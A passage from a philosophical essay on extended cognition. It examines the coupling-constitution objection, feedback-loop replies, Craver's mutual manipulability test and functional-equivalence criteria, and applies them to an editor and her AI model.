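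Favela and his coauthors interpret these patterns as signs of a single healthy system. But they did not interfere with either tool, as the mouse experiments did, and they did not record eye movements when people judged by sight. They also did not report how the hand moves when it holds a switched-off torch, so the exponent might only reflect how people wave their arms. They mention that coastlines and broccoli have similar self-repeating patterns, so such patterns alone cannot show that a system is cognitive. They leave readers to decide whether the data favor extended cognition or a brain-based explanation.

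These methods would not help much with Ana in any case, because she makes only one decision per submission. Favela and his coauthors needed at least 1,024 measurements from each trial, which a motion sensor collects in about ten seconds.

### The coupling-constitution objection

Even if an experiment established strong two-way influence between a person and a device, Adams and Aizawa would call it a fallacy to conclude that the device is part of the person's thinking. They imagine someone who always carries a rock, uses it a lot and trusts it completely. If coupling were enough, the rock would be part of that person's memory.

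They add that calling a process cognitive because it is coupled to a cognitive agent doesn't help, since we would then need to know what makes the agent cognitive. The answer has to come from the nature of the process itself. The blog post *What C-C Fallacy? 6* (The Bounds of Cognition, 2010) makes the same objection to Clark and Chalmers's passage about coupled systems.

The objection applies to two steps. The first goes from "the person and the device affect each other" to "they form a single system". The second goes from "they form a single system that performs a cognitive task" to "what the device does is cognitive". Adams and Aizawa can accept the first step for the gardener and her shears and still reject the second.

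Adams and Maher reply that the objection misdescribes the argument. Haugeland says that he and the road together make up a third thing, the system that finds San Jose, not that the road becomes part of him. In a steam engine with a governor, spinning weights control a valve, and the valve's effect on the engine changes how fast the weights spin. The weights and the valve are both parts of the governed engine, even though the weights are not part of the valve.

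They also think the pencil joke uses the wrong example. A mathematician who writes "2 + 2 = 4" already knows the answer, and the pencil only records it. In long multiplication, the positions of the digits on the paper help to produce the answer. This is a good reply to the joke, but it relies on what the paper contributes to the calculation, not on coupling alone. Adams and Maher acknowledge this and read coupling as one step in an argument that also needs the external item to be functionally equivalent to something inside the person.

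Rupert questions whether we need to posit a larger system made up of the person and the external object. Psychology's success in studying individuals gives us good reason to believe that each person has an integrated cognitive system inside them. That system and its interaction with the tiles are enough to explain what a Scrabble player does. A defender of extended cognition needs the same inner system, tiles and interaction, and then adds the larger system.

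Clark and Chalmers thought simplicity favored their explanation because it avoids a long list of inputs and actions. Rupert seems to have the stronger argument, because anyone who wants to predict the player's next word must explain how the player reads and moves the tiles, whatever they call the player and tiles together. But Rupert accepts that a system including external things would be cognitive if it were integrated in the same way as the system inside the person.

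### The reply from feedback loops

Another reply is that some kinds of causal interaction do make two things into one system. Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, argues that cognition extends when, and only when, the person and the object interact continuously and mutually. Each keeps changing in response to the other, so their contributions combine nonlinearly. We can divide a result of 3*x* + 2*y* into a part that comes from *x* and a part that comes from *y*, but we can't divide *x* times *y* this way, because the effect of changing *x* depends on *y*.

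Palermos accepts that this condition may exclude shopping lists and directory services, which do not respond to the person using them. Otto's notebook might also fail, because nothing in it changes while he reads. Since the notebook is the best-known example of extended cognition, the condition was at least not chosen to get the expected answer.

*Diachronic Constitution* argues that continuous reciprocal causation can itself be a form of constitution. Philosophers usually separate causation from constitution. When a baseball breaks a window, the cause is distinct from the effect and comes before it, whereas the marble that constitutes a statue is in the same place as the statue at the same time. Kirchhoff argued in 2015 that constitution can unfold over time, though he still distinguished it from causation. *Diachronic Constitution* drops the distinction for some complex systems. When a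 loud noise frightens a crowd, people's movements produce a common direction, which then constrains how each person moves. The people constitute the crowd's movement by interacting over time.

This shows that causation and constitution can go together, but it doesn't settle the case of a person and a device. We already know that the people are parts of the crowd, and the loop runs between them and the whole. The loop between Ana and her assistant runs between two separate things, and whether they are parts of a larger cognitive process is disputed. Evidence about that would have to connect the assistant to the whole activity of judging, which the mutual manipulability test tries to do.

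In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth answer the objection with a computer simulation in which they evolved two very simple agents that interact through sound. The interaction had properties that they could not reduce to the contributions of the separate agents, and the agents' neural networks behaved in ways that are mathematically impossible for those networks in isolation. They conclude that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of how nonlinear interactions make up a system.

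But new behavior doesn't always require mutual influence. Suppose a quantity *x* changes at a rate that depends only on its own present value. It can't oscillate, because it would have to rise through a value at one time and fall through the same value at another. If *x* is instead linked to a second quantity *y*, so that *x* changes at the rate −*y* and *y* changes at the rate *x*, both will oscillate. But *x* would also oscillate if a steady outside rhythm drove it and *x* had no effect on that rhythm. Behavior that is impossible in isolation therefore shows only that something outside matters, which defenders of embedded cognition already accept.

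The reply that appeals to feedback loops best supports the step from mutual influence to a single system. If each side's behavior constantly depends on the other's, it makes sense to model them together, as engineers do with the governor and the engine. But this coupling doesn't show that what the external part does is cognitive, since the governor and the engine are coupled this way too and don't think.

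Zhao faces the same difficulty in answering the objection that a model of the weather, however accurate, is not weather. Zhao replies that a weather model is outside the atmosphere, whereas an AI in a continuous feedback loop with its user is inside the user's cognitive process. But suppose forecasters used the model to decide where to seed clouds, then fed measurements of the resulting rainfall back into it. The model and the weather would affect each other, but the model still wouldn't be part of the weather.

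Palermos's condition distinguishes two ways Ana might use her assistant. If she reads its recommendation and then makes up her mind, there is no loop while she is judging that submission. There is a loop if she argues with the assistant for ten minutes and each of its answers depends on her last objection. But she could have the same argument with a colleague on the phone, and few people would say the colleague had become part of her mind.

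## From cause to part: the mutual manipulability test

Many things influence Ana's judging without being part of it, including her coffee and the electricity that runs her computer. Neuroscientists face the same problem in the brain, where many processes affect a task but only some belong to the mechanism that performs it. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, described how they tell the two apart in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Kaplan proposed using Craver's mutual manipulability test to find out whether cognition extends.

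### Two interventions and a condition

Kaplan illustrates the test with experiments on touch. In the 1960s, Vernon Mountcastle's team applied a vibrating probe to monkeys' skin and found neurons in the cortex that fired in time with the vibration. But the neurons might have responded to the vibration without helping the monkeys to judge it. In 1998, Ranulfo Romo's team trained monkeys to report which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with direct electrical stimulation of these neurons. The monkeys did as well as before. Together, the experiments measured how stimulating the skin affected the neurons and how stimulating the neurons affected the monkeys' judgments.

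Craver's test requires evidence in both directions. Let ψ stand for the whole activity, such as comparing vibrations, and φ for what the candidate part does, such as firing. The candidate is part of the activity if it meets these conditions:

- In a bottom-up intervention, the experimenter changes φ, and ψ changes as a result.
- In a top-down intervention, the experimenter changes ψ, usually by engaging the subject in the task, and φ changes as a result.
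- φ happens within the space and time that ψ occupies. This is the parthood condition.

An intervention on φ must not affect ψ except through φ. If a drug silenced the neurons but also made the monkeys sleepy, the experimenter could not tell whether silencing the neurons had caused a drop in performance.

Kaplan left out the parthood condition, an omission that he and his coauthors regret in a later paper. Krickel shows why the condition matters. Being tired makes people sleep, and sleeping makes them less tired, so each changes the other, but neither is part of the other. Parthood alone isn't enough either. A mouse digests its food while it swims through a maze, but digestion isn't part of how it finds its way.

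### From gravity to Otto's notebook

Kaplan starts with gravity. When experimenters had people reach for targets at about double and about half normal gravity, their movements followed different paths and ended in different places, so gravity passes the bottom-up half of the test. But reaching for something doesn't change gravity, so it fails the top-down half, and Kaplan classes it as a background condition.

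The heart is harder to exclude, because a difficult mental task can make it beat faster. Kaplan replies that stopping someone's heart would stop them recognizing objects, but speeding it up would not change what they recognize. In 2018, he, Christopher Hewitson and John Sutton developed this reply using the idea of causal specificity. A cause is specific if small changes to it produce correspondingly precise changes in the effect, as with a radio's tuning dial but not its power switch. The heart is like the switch, while Otto's notebook is more like the dial because each address written in it would send him somewhere different.

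Geckos climb walls using millions of tiny hairs, which cling by van der Waals forces, weak attractions between molecules that are very close together. Changing the wall's surface changes how strongly the gecko grips. According to Kaplan, gripping does not change the wall, so the wall is another background condition. This is less clear than he suggests. Van der Waals forces involve small shifts of electric charge in both surfaces, so gripping does change the wall slightly. The top-down half of the test therefore needs some standard for how large a change has to be to count.

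Bluefin tuna swim about seven times faster than estimates of their muscle power would allow. They do it partly by flapping their tails to create vortices and then pushing off them. Removing the vortices would slow the fish, and getting the fish to swim produces them, so the vortices pass both halves of the test and Kaplan counts them as part of the swimming mechanism. Ocean currents also affect the tuna's speed, but the tuna does not create them, so the currents fail the second half.

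Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022), in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, support this verdict with real experiments on other fish. Researchers who filmed the water behind swimming fish found that black surfperch shed vortices backwards, which gives useful thrust, while bluegill sunfish shed them largely sideways. Other researchers placed fish among artificial vortices and found that the fish held their position while using their muscles less. This second result is weaker evidence for the bottom-up half than it might seem, because the experimenters, not the fish, had made the vortices.

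For the bottom-up half of the test, Kaplan uses Andy Clark's point, familiar from Twin Otto, that a wrong address in Otto's notebook would send him to the wrong street. For the top-down half, Kaplan expects that giving Otto memory tasks would lead him to write new entries and revise old ones. The notebook therefore passes, although Kaplan calls the result provisional because nobody has done the experiment.

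The result also depends on how broadly one describes the activity. While Otto looks up the museum's address, nothing in the notebook changes, so the notebook fails the test for that activity, as the gecko's wall does. It passes only if the activity includes the writing Otto does over days or weeks. But a shopping list can pass in a similar way. Deleting "milk" changes what the shopper buys, and shopping changes the list if she crosses items off. Few defenders of extended cognition would want to count a list she throws away at the checkout as part of her cognition.

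Kaplan also claims only that passing the test is sufficient for being a part, and he warns that failing it does not prove that something isn't a part. He therefore lacks good grounds for excluding gravity, because the only evidence against it is that it fails the test.

### Copying colored blocks

In 1995, Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz published the experiment that both sides discuss most. On a computer screen, participants saw a pattern of colored blocks, a supply of loose blocks, and an empty workspace. They used a mouse to copy the pattern as quickly and accurately as they could while the researchers tracked their eye movements.

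Someone who memorized a block's color and position together would need to look at the pattern once for each block. Participants usually looked at least twice, once before picking up a block, apparently to get its color, and again before putting it down, to get its position. That makes about sixteen looks for a pattern of eight blocks, the size that Luo and Franchak (2022) give. Gillett and colleagues estimate that people would have needed only four if they had made full use of their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds.

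In another version, participants had to keep their eyes on the center of the screen, and they took about three times as long. They could still see the pattern from there, and the researchers ran further controls to check that blurred vision did not explain the delay. Kaplan concludes that eye movements pass both halves of the test, because giving people the task produces characteristic eye movements, and preventing those movements changes how people perform it.

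The embedded view can explain the same results. In *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, Pelz, one of the experimenters, points out that people could easily have memorized several blocks at a time. He thinks they balanced the effort of remembering against the effort of looking. On that account, people use their eyes to get information when looking takes less effort than remembering. If someone prevents them from looking, they have to remember more and the work slows down.

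Eyes are parts of the body, so this experiment could at most show that cognition extends beyond the brain. Outside the body, the pattern on the screen stores the information, but it fails the top-down half of the test because copying the pattern doesn't change it.

### Can anyone change a whole without touching its parts?

Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* (2017), argue that no experiment can do what Kaplan wants. Their first objection concerns top-down interventions. For example, nobody can make a choir louder without making at least one singer louder. The choir's loudness doesn't cause the singer to sing louder, since the singer's voice is part of it, so anyone who changes the choir's loudness must also change the singer's by a separate route. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed", like a thick finger that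 presses two keys at once.

If eye movements are part of copying, then asking someone to copy a pattern is also a fat-handed intervention, which Craver's test does not allow. The same applies to neurons, so the test, taken strictly, implies that nothing in the brain is part of cognition either. Since nobody in this debate believes that, Baumgartner and Wilutzky consider a looser test.

James Woodward, whose definition of a clean intervention Craver had used, later made an exception for fat-handed interventions that change both a whole and the parts that make it up. With that exception, the test applies to the block experiment. But the tester has to decide what the parts are before running the test. Someone who doesn't already think that eye movements help to make up the copying will say that fixing the gaze changed the eye movements, which then slowed the copying, and that this is ordinary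 causation.

Baumgartner and Wilutzky also argue that the evidence can never establish constitution. Suppose one switch controls a lamp and a fan. Anyone who uses only the switch will find that they always change together, just as the choir and its singers do. An experimenter who unplugs the fan and sees the lamp stay on has shown that the fan is not part of the lamp's shining. But even if every attempt to separate two things has failed, the next might still succeed, so experiments can refute a claim that something is a part but can't prove it.

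Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that the choice between the two hypotheses has to rest on other virtues. The hypothesis that one thing is part of another explains why nobody has managed to separate them and predicts that nobody will. The hypothesis of a common cause is simpler, and in the case of extended cognition it fits better with what most cognitive scientists already believe. They expect each side to favor the virtues that support its own view.

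The point about proof is less damaging than it sounds. No finite number of experiments proves any general claim in science, but researchers have good reason to believe many of them. The point applies equally to neurons. The more serious charge is that the test assumes an answer to the disputed question.

### A test from input to output

Craver has since revised his account. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, which he wrote with Glennan and Povich, describes an activity as a process that runs from an input to an output. The parts of the mechanism are whatever lies causally between the two. For example, when someone taps a roundworm on the head, it backs up. The tap is the input, the backing up is the output, and the parts include certain neurons and muscles. Harinen (2014) had already proposed a similar account in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*.

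In the revised test's top-down experiments, the experimenter gives the input and checks that the candidate part becomes active while the output occurs. In bottom-up experiments, the experimenter blocks or stimulates the candidate and watches the output. Craver and colleagues add that the candidate must do the same kind of thing, to a similar degree, in both. Because the experimenter never acts on the whole process at once, the problem of fat hands does not arise.

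Gillett and colleagues apply this to the block experiment. The instructions, the starting pattern and the signal to begin are the input, and the participant's performance is the output. The input sets off eye movements, and restricting the eye movements changes the performance. Krickel has a similar solution. She divides an activity into phases. Changing the pattern early on alters later eye movements, which alter what the participant does next.

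Both papers also deny that the parthood condition assumes the answer, because something can happen within the space and time of an activity without being a constituent of it, as the mouse's digestion does. Krickel adds that it would be strange to deny that eye movements meet the condition. One would have to say that the copying pauses whenever the eyes move or that it happens somewhere else, and the only reason to say it happens somewhere else is the belief that cognition takes place solely in the brain.

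This works for eyes because the whole person does the copying. It works less well for Ana's assistant, which may keep its memory on a server hundreds of miles away. Whether that server is within the space Ana's judging occupies depends on whether the assistant is part of her judging, which is what the tester wants to find out.

In *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, Kirchhoff (2017) instead interprets mutual manipulability as a case of continuous reciprocal causation, which he thinks can itself be a form of constitution. This removes the conflict between causing and constituting, but it has the same problems as the earlier reply based on feedback loops.

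In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (*Ergo*, 2025), Baumgartner and Casini reply that the revised test no longer does what the original was meant to do. If the parts of an activity are whatever lies between its input and its output, looking for parts is just looking for intermediate causes. A defender of embedded cognition already accepts that Otto's notebook comes causally between his hearing about the exhibition and his arrival at 53rd Street, so calling it a part for that reason adds no claim that the two sides dispute.

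They also show that a candidate can pass every step of the revised test without contributing to the process. Suppose the assistant responds to new submissions only at weekends, influences Ana only on weekdays, and keeps nothing from one day to the next. A tester who ran the top-down experiment on a Sunday and the bottom-up experiments on a Monday would get positive results from all of them, even though no submission ever affected Ana through the assistant. A tester can rule this out by running both kinds of experiment under the same conditions and checking that submissions influence Ana through the assistant.

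Craver and colleagues offer the revised test, like the original, as sufficient but not necessary. Baumgartner and Casini object that it can therefore never exclude anything, which makes it poorly suited to this debate, since it can only support extension. They also question Craver and colleagues' example of a part that the test would miss, the bracket that holds the axle between a bicycle's pedals. Pedaling does not change the bracket, but Craver and colleagues count it as part of the mechanism that moves the bicycle. If fixed supports like this count as parts, it is hard to see why gravity would not.

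Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that starts from the fat-handedness that undermined the original test. On this theory, a set of things that happen within an activity are parts of it if nobody can change the activity without changing at least one of them, and if this would no longer hold with any member removed from the set. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe constitution on this theory as the best explanation of why nobody can separate the whole from its parts.

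The theory can exclude things, but it seems to favor the brain. Presumably nothing can change how Ana judges a story without changing something in her brain. A set of brain processes would then meet the requirement without the assistant. A defender of extension would have to find a different set that is incomplete without the assistant.

### Arms pass too

Even if these problems can be solved, Krickel points out that the test would still count too many things as parts. In the block experiment, holding a participant's arm still would disrupt the copying, and changing the pattern would change how the arm moves. Arm movements therefore pass both halves of the test, and they clearly happen within the copying. By the same reasoning, lips are part of speaking. Krickel calls this the challenge of trivial extendedness.

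Causal specificity excludes the heart but not the arm, because nudging someone's arm as they put down a block shifts the block by a corresponding amount. Krickel accepts that the arm is part of the copying mechanism but denies that this makes it part of cognition.

Krickel's remedy relies on her distinction between capacities and behavior. Psychologists rarely care how people copy blocks. They use copying to study a capacity such as working memory, which she defines by its input and output: a person receives some information and recalls it a short time later. Many tasks fit that description, and she counts a component as cognitive only if it is part of the mechanism in every task that shows the capacity. Arm movements do not count, because participants who told a computer where to put each block would still be using working memory but not their arms.

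The case of eye movements is less clear. Krickel imagines blindfolded people copying a pattern by touch and leaves open whether they could do it. Gillett and colleagues think it plausible that eye movements belong to the mechanism in every version, but that seems wrong. Someone who hears a phone number and repeats it with their eyes shut is using working memory as Krickel defines it, without having to look back at anything. If eye movements aren't part of every version, the best-known experimental example of extension fails her condition.

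Krickel is more hopeful about gestures. People gesture even when nobody can see them, such as on the phone or in the dark. They gesture more when a problem is hard, and they solve fewer problems when they are not allowed to gesture. Krickel suggests that gestures may be cognitive components of solving spatial problems, such as working out which way a gear will turn. To prove this, researchers would have to find gestures in every kind of task that shows this capacity, whereas one task without them would refute it. The same standard applies to the claim that any brain region is a component.

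Otto's notebook is a better test of the remedy than eyes or gestures because it is outside the body. The capacity here is recalling addresses. Otto might walk to the museum, tell a taxi driver where to go, or write the address on an envelope. He uses his legs only for the first task and his voice only for the second, but he uses the notebook for all three. He doesn't even need his eyes, because a friend could read the entry aloud. Under the remedy, the notebook is therefore a better candidate for being part of this capacity than any part of Otto's body below the neck.

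Krickel expects memory to work differently in patients and healthy people, so she would compare Otto only with others like him. Inga's ability to recall addresses without a notebook therefore wouldn't refute the claim. Otto's failure when someone takes his notebook away doesn't count against the claim either, because Krickel counts only successful performances as showing a capacity.

Under these two rules, the remedy favors counting Otto's notebook as part of his cognition, because he has no other way to succeed and so the notebook appears in every successful performance. Someone with a healthy memory who uses a notebook just as often, but could sometimes manage without it, would get the opposite verdict only because they depend on it less.

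### Ana's assistant

With Ana's general consent, an experimenter edits the assistant's record of her forgotten policy on stories narrated by animals, so that it shows her welcoming them. The assistant starts recommending such stories, and Ana accepts more of them than before, while her other decisions stay much the same. The assistant's memory passes the bottom-up half of the test because changing it changed Ana's decisions about these stories.

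Ana then leaves to edit a poetry magazine. Her decisions and her reasons for them change, and within weeks the assistant has stored new preferences about rhyme and line length, so it also passes the top-down half of the test.

These results show that the assistant's memory and Ana's decisions influence each other in specific ways, unlike a background condition such as the office's power supply. A power cut would stop the recommendations, but no adjustment to the voltage would make Ana favor stories narrated by animals, and her move to a poetry magazine does not change the voltage.

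They do not show that the memory is part of her judging, because the pile of submissions on her desk would pass too. Different submissions lead to different decisions, and when Ana changes magazines, poems arrive instead of stories, yet nobody would say the submissions are part of her judging. The revised test correctly excludes them because they are the input, and so do not lie between input and output.

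But the assistant's success also looks less impressive under the revised test. Ana's new job changes the assistant's memory only after she has made some decisions, because the assistant stores those decisions. When a particular poem arrives, the memory is already fixed, like the bracket on the bicycle. The assistant then searches its memory and makes a recommendation before Ana decides. To test single judgments, a tester should therefore vary the poem, record what the assistant retrieves, and then alter what it retrieves to see whether Ana decides differently. The change of magazine is evidence about how her judging develops over months.

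Krickel's remedy raises a further problem for counting the assistant as part of Ana's cognition. She also judges poems without it, when she reads a printed manuscript on a train or hears a poet at a festival. The assistant is therefore specific to how she works at her desk, as the arm is specific to copying with a mouse. If she became so used to the assistant that she could no longer judge a poem alone, it would take part in every judgment she made. It would then count as part of her cognition because she had lost a skill.

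## Functional equivalence: how alike, and how to measure it

The submissions on Ana's desk influence her decisions but do none of the judging, so they fail the condition of functional equivalence. To apply that condition to a notebook or an assistant, a tester has to choose the comparison's level of detail, or grain. Otto's notebook does the same job as Inga's memory at a coarse grain, since each stores an address and supplies it later, but the two have little in common at a fine grain.

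### What notebooks don't do

Rupert's argument against extended memory relies on fine details of how human memory works. In one kind of experiment, people learn pairs of names, such as John and his wife Sally. The experimenter then announces that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks people to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than the original list because knowing that John goes with Sally makes it harder to learn that he now goes with Mary, an effect psychologists call negative transfer.

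Someone with a notebook avoids interference from the old list. She writes "John, Mary" on a fresh page and reads it back when the experimenter says "John". She gets every pair right at the first attempt, so there is no gradual learning to measure. People sometimes lose their notebooks, but Rupert sees no reason why those losses, plotted on a graph, should follow the same pattern as forgetting.

Rupert also cites the generation effect: people remember material better if they produce it themselves. In 1969, Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower had some people read sentences that linked two words, such as "The cow chased the ball", while others made up their own. Those who made up sentences remembered the pairs better. Rupert argues that the two groups would do equally well with their notebooks open, since composing a sentence doesn't make it easier to find on the page. A person could choose to organize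 a notebook so that her own sentences were easier to find, but the effect in human memory isn't optional.

Speed matters too. Rupert points out that people keep track of long conversations in their heads, and that doing so by writing notes and flipping through them would ruin the conversation. The example is dated because software can now transcribe speech and find an earlier remark almost instantly, though the person still has to read the result while the other speaker waits.

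Rupert treats these effects as central because psychologists of memory study them. If functionalists take the role of memory from the best psychological theories, that role includes interference, the generation effect, and regular learning and forgetting curves, and a notebook doesn't play that role. A defender of extension could appeal instead to "generic memory", meaning any way of storing and retrieving information. Rupert replies that such a broad category explains almost nothing. Suppose a man lives in a library and has access to every book in it. To explain which questions he answers and how quickly, we need to know what he remembers and what he has to look up, but the broad category doesn't distinguish between the two.

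### The case for a coarser comparison

Andy Clark replies by imagining a Martian, or an unusual human, whose memory lacks one of these features. Wadham's *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* gives the example of a creature that doesn't remember the last items on a list best but is otherwise like us. Clark thinks it would be absurdly human-centered to deny that this creature has a memory. If it does have one, then lacking the same feature isn't enough to rule out Otto's notebook as memory.

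Wheeler gives the similar example of a person whose brain stores and retrieves information well but shows no generation effect. Psychologists would be keen to study this person, but none would conclude that they had no memory. Wheeler infers that the generation effect distinguishes one kind of memory from another, not memory from everything else. He adds that the broad category of memory is useful after all, since psychologists would rely on it to treat this person as an unusual case of memory.

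Rowlands had objected that each side assumes a version of functionalism that supports its own conclusion. Rupert's argument depends on a fine-grained version that favors the human brain, and Wheeler's depends on a coarse-grained one that favors extension. Wheeler thinks his example breaks the deadlock because the unusual memory is entirely inside a head, so someone with no interest in extended cognition could accept it.

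The example shows that memory doesn't require the generation effect, but Otto's notebook also lacks negative transfer, a learning curve and much else. Wadham compares Clark's method to insisting that a drumstick is a pen. If someone objects that it doesn't write, the owner can reply that a pen without ink doesn't either. If someone objects that it doesn't look like a pen, he can invent a pen that doesn't look like one. He could answer every objection this way without showing that the drumstick is a pen.

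According to Wadham, something similar may be true of belief. People usually adjust their beliefs to the evidence and can't simply choose them, and blinding a person doesn't cut them off from their beliefs, as it would cut Otto off from his notebook. A state might lack any one of these features and still be a belief, but perhaps not if it lacks most of them. Wadham claims that whether Otto has a belief about the museum stays an open question until someone considers the missing features together, which Clark doesn't do in his examples.

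### Martians and the Mayan calendar

Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that a coarse grain lets in far more than Clark wants. His argument has four steps:

1. A creature can have a mind without being like us in detail. A Martian made of green slime, whose pain faded at a different rate and who learned at a different speed, could still think.
2. A functionalist can accept this only by comparing roles at a grain coarse enough to include such Martians.
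3. For any external resource a person has, we can imagine a Martian with something in its head that does the same thing. At that grain, it would be part of the Martian's cognition.
4. By the parity principle, the person's external resource must then be part of the person's cognition too.

Wheeler repeats Sprevak's example of a desktop computer with a program that can calculate dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years ahead. The computer's owner has never run the program. If a Martian had the same unused program in its head, we would probably count it among the Martian's cognitive abilities. By the same standard, the computer's owner already has an extended cognitive process for calculating Mayan dates. Sprevak finds this absurd and concludes that defenders of extension must either accept such results or give up extension altogether. He thinks the absurdity also counts against functionalism.

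Clark could try to exclude the calendar program by requiring that people regularly use a resource, trust it and have easy access to it. But Sprevak can imagine Martians who fail each of these conditions, such as one that checks every memory for plausibility before acting on it. We would still say that it had beliefs. Wadham points out that this is the drumstick argument again. Clark could answer that belief requires some combination of the conditions, even if no single one is necessary. His critics could then say the same about the features that Otto's notebook lacks.

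Wheeler rejects step 3 because being inside a head doesn't make something cognitive, so a program that isn't cognitive on a desk wouldn't become cognitive in a Martian. This is consistent with the parity principle, under which location is irrelevant. But Wheeler admits that his reaction depends on which case he considers first. If he starts with the Martian, the program seems cognitive because he pictures it as already connected to the rest of the Martian's mental life, whereas if he starts with the computer, he pictures a separate piece of software. This suggests that our judgments depend more on the program's connections than on what it calculates.

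Wheeler's reply also needs a definition of cognition that doesn't mention location, so that we can tell which things in a Martian's head are cognitive. He hopes science will supply one. If it did, we could apply the definition directly to Otto's notebook, without imagining the notebook inside anyone's head.

*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* proposes a different way to grant Martians mental states without counting the calendar program as part of a person's mind. The role that defines mental states in general might be coarse, while the role that defines human beliefs might include specific connections to consciousness and deliberate judgment. Martians would have their own states with their own connections. The records in a human's notebook might lack the connections that human beliefs have, and they certainly have no connections to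 Martian mental states. This seems the best reply to Sprevak, but a defender of extended cognition may not want it, because it could also exclude Otto's notebook.

### What would justify a choice of grain

The grain of the comparison does not by itself determine whether it favors extension or the brain. Wheeler gives the example of artificial neural networks, which usually get slightly worse when they lose a few units, whereas many conventional programs stop working if someone deletes a line. A mind may need this robustness, which may depend on fine details of how the units affect one another, but a network on a phone can have those details too.

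The best reason to choose a grain is that it fits what the tester wants to explain or predict. A psychologist who wants to predict which addresses Otto will confuse needs a grain at which interference matters, and at that grain Otto and Inga are very different. Someone who wants to predict whether Otto will get to the museum can ignore interference, and then he and Inga are alike. Rupert is therefore right about much of the laboratory study of memory, and Clark and Chalmers are right about ordinary explanations of what people do. Whether a notebook is equivalent to memory depends on the purpose of the comparison, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks there must be a single fact about where a person's mind stops.

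The choice of grain still isn't arbitrary. The tester should make it before seeing how the device performs, and should test it on undisputed cases of cognition inside the head. A grain is too fine if it implies that people with unusual memories have no memory at all, and too coarse if it implies that people who live in libraries remember every book there.

Suppose Ana tends to judge a story more harshly after reading several excellent ones, and her assistant doesn't. The test can ignore this difference, because an editor without that tendency would still be judging submissions. Which stories she considers similar and what reasons she gives matter more. If Ana rejected stories for being sentimental and her assistant rejected the same stories for being long, their tastes would differ, and they would disagree about a short sentimental story.

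### Resources that work unlike the brain

Menary and Sutton question whether an external resource has to resemble anything in the brain. Their view, complementarity, is that external systems extend cognition by doing what the brain does not. In *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, Sutton calls arguments from the parity principle the first wave of thinking about the extended mind, and arguments from complementarity the second. He draws on the psychologist Merlin Donald, who called external symbols "exograms" by analogy with engrams, the brain's memory traces. Exograms last longer than engrams, hold more, and are easier to copy between media. People can also search and rearrange them in more ways.

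On this view, the differences Rupert lists between notebooks and human memory are what make notebooks useful. A notebook that mixed up similar entries and lost most of its contents within a week would be more like human memory, but it would be no use to Otto. Similarly, someone who multiplies large numbers on paper relies on the digits staying where she wrote them, whereas she would tend to lose track of digits held in mind.

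Ana might forget her policy on animal narrators and accept a story told by a fox, even though her assistant had applied the policy and recommended declining it. A test of equivalence would count this as an error by the assistant, but reminding Ana of decisions she has forgotten may be the most useful thing it does.

Complementarity is a good reason to deny that every external part of a cognitive process must resemble an inner one, but it makes extension harder to distinguish from mere help. A telescope does what eyes can't, and an accountant does what many clients can't, but few people would say that either becomes part of the person being helped. Resemblance to an inner process at least gave a reason to call what the resource does cognitive. Defenders of complementarity need another reason, and they usually appeal to how closely the person and the resource work together. Opponents who hold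 the embedded view can accept every example. They also think the brain relies on external things because those things have properties it lacks.

### Three requirements for equivalence

Zhao keeps functional equivalence as a necessary condition and divides it into three requirements:

- **Output fidelity.** In a blind test, people can't tell the system's outputs from the person's.
- **Generalization.** The system gives appropriate outputs for new kinds of input, at a rate comparable to the person's own consistency on them.
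- **Structural correspondence.** The relations among the system's internal representations match those in the person's thinking. If the person considers two things similar, the system should represent them as similar.

Matching outputs isn't enough for functional equivalence. A lookup table of Ana's past decisions would reproduce them perfectly, but it couldn't generalize to a new story, and the order of its entries wouldn't reflect which stories she considers similar. Zhao regards a system that memorizes without generalizing as a record, not an extension of cognition.

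For the blind test, an experimenter could give Ana's colleagues pairs of rejection letters, one by Ana and one by the assistant, and ask them to pick out the assistant's. If they are right only half the time, they are doing no better than guessing. Zhao would also accept a higher rate if judges do about as well at telling two humans apart. That alternative is too generous, because if colleagues can tell Ana's letters from another editor's nine times out of ten, the assistant could pass even if its letters were nothing like hers.

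To test structure, the experimenter could show Ana three stories at a time and ask which two are most alike. Language models represent texts as long lists of numbers, and the lists are closer together for texts the model treats as more similar. Ana might pair a ghost story with a story about divorce because both are about grief. If the assistant places the ghost story closer to a story about vampires, the structures differ, even if it would make the right decision on all three.

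### The threshold and Ana's results

Zhao gives each cognitive function a score between 0 and 1, written φ, for how well a brain or an AI system performs it. The AI is functionally equivalent for the function *c* if

φ(*c*, AI) ≥ (1 − δ) × φ(*c*, human)

Here δ is the tolerance, or how far below the human score the AI may fall. Zhao sets it to the coefficient of variation across people, which is the standard deviation of their scores divided by the average. In Zhao's example, people predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day with 75% accuracy. With a tolerance of 8%, the AI must reach 0.92 × 75%, or 69%. (Zhao writes the spread as "±8%". If this meant 8 percentage points, the tolerance would be 8/75, or about 10.7%, and the threshold would be 67%.)

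To apply this to Ana, an experimenter has her judge the same submissions twice, several weeks apart, without seeing the assistant's recommendations. Seeing them could make her agree with both the assistant and her own earlier judgments. Her records from the past six months can't be used because she saw a recommendation before every decision.

On 200 submissions of familiar kinds, Ana agrees with her own earlier decisions 80% of the time. With the same tolerance of 8%, the threshold is 0.92 × 80%, or 73.6%. The assistant predicts 74% of her earlier decisions, so it passes. On 100 submissions of new kinds, she agrees with herself 78% of the time, which gives a threshold of about 71.8%. The assistant predicts only 60% of her decisions on these, so it fails.

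The failure is much clearer than the pass. With 200 submissions, the standard error of the assistant's score is about 3 percentage points, more than the 0.4 points by which it passed. With 100 submissions, the standard error is about 5 points, and the assistant fell almost 12 points short. It fails Zhao's second requirement, but it may still have learned something about the new kinds of submission, since it did better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

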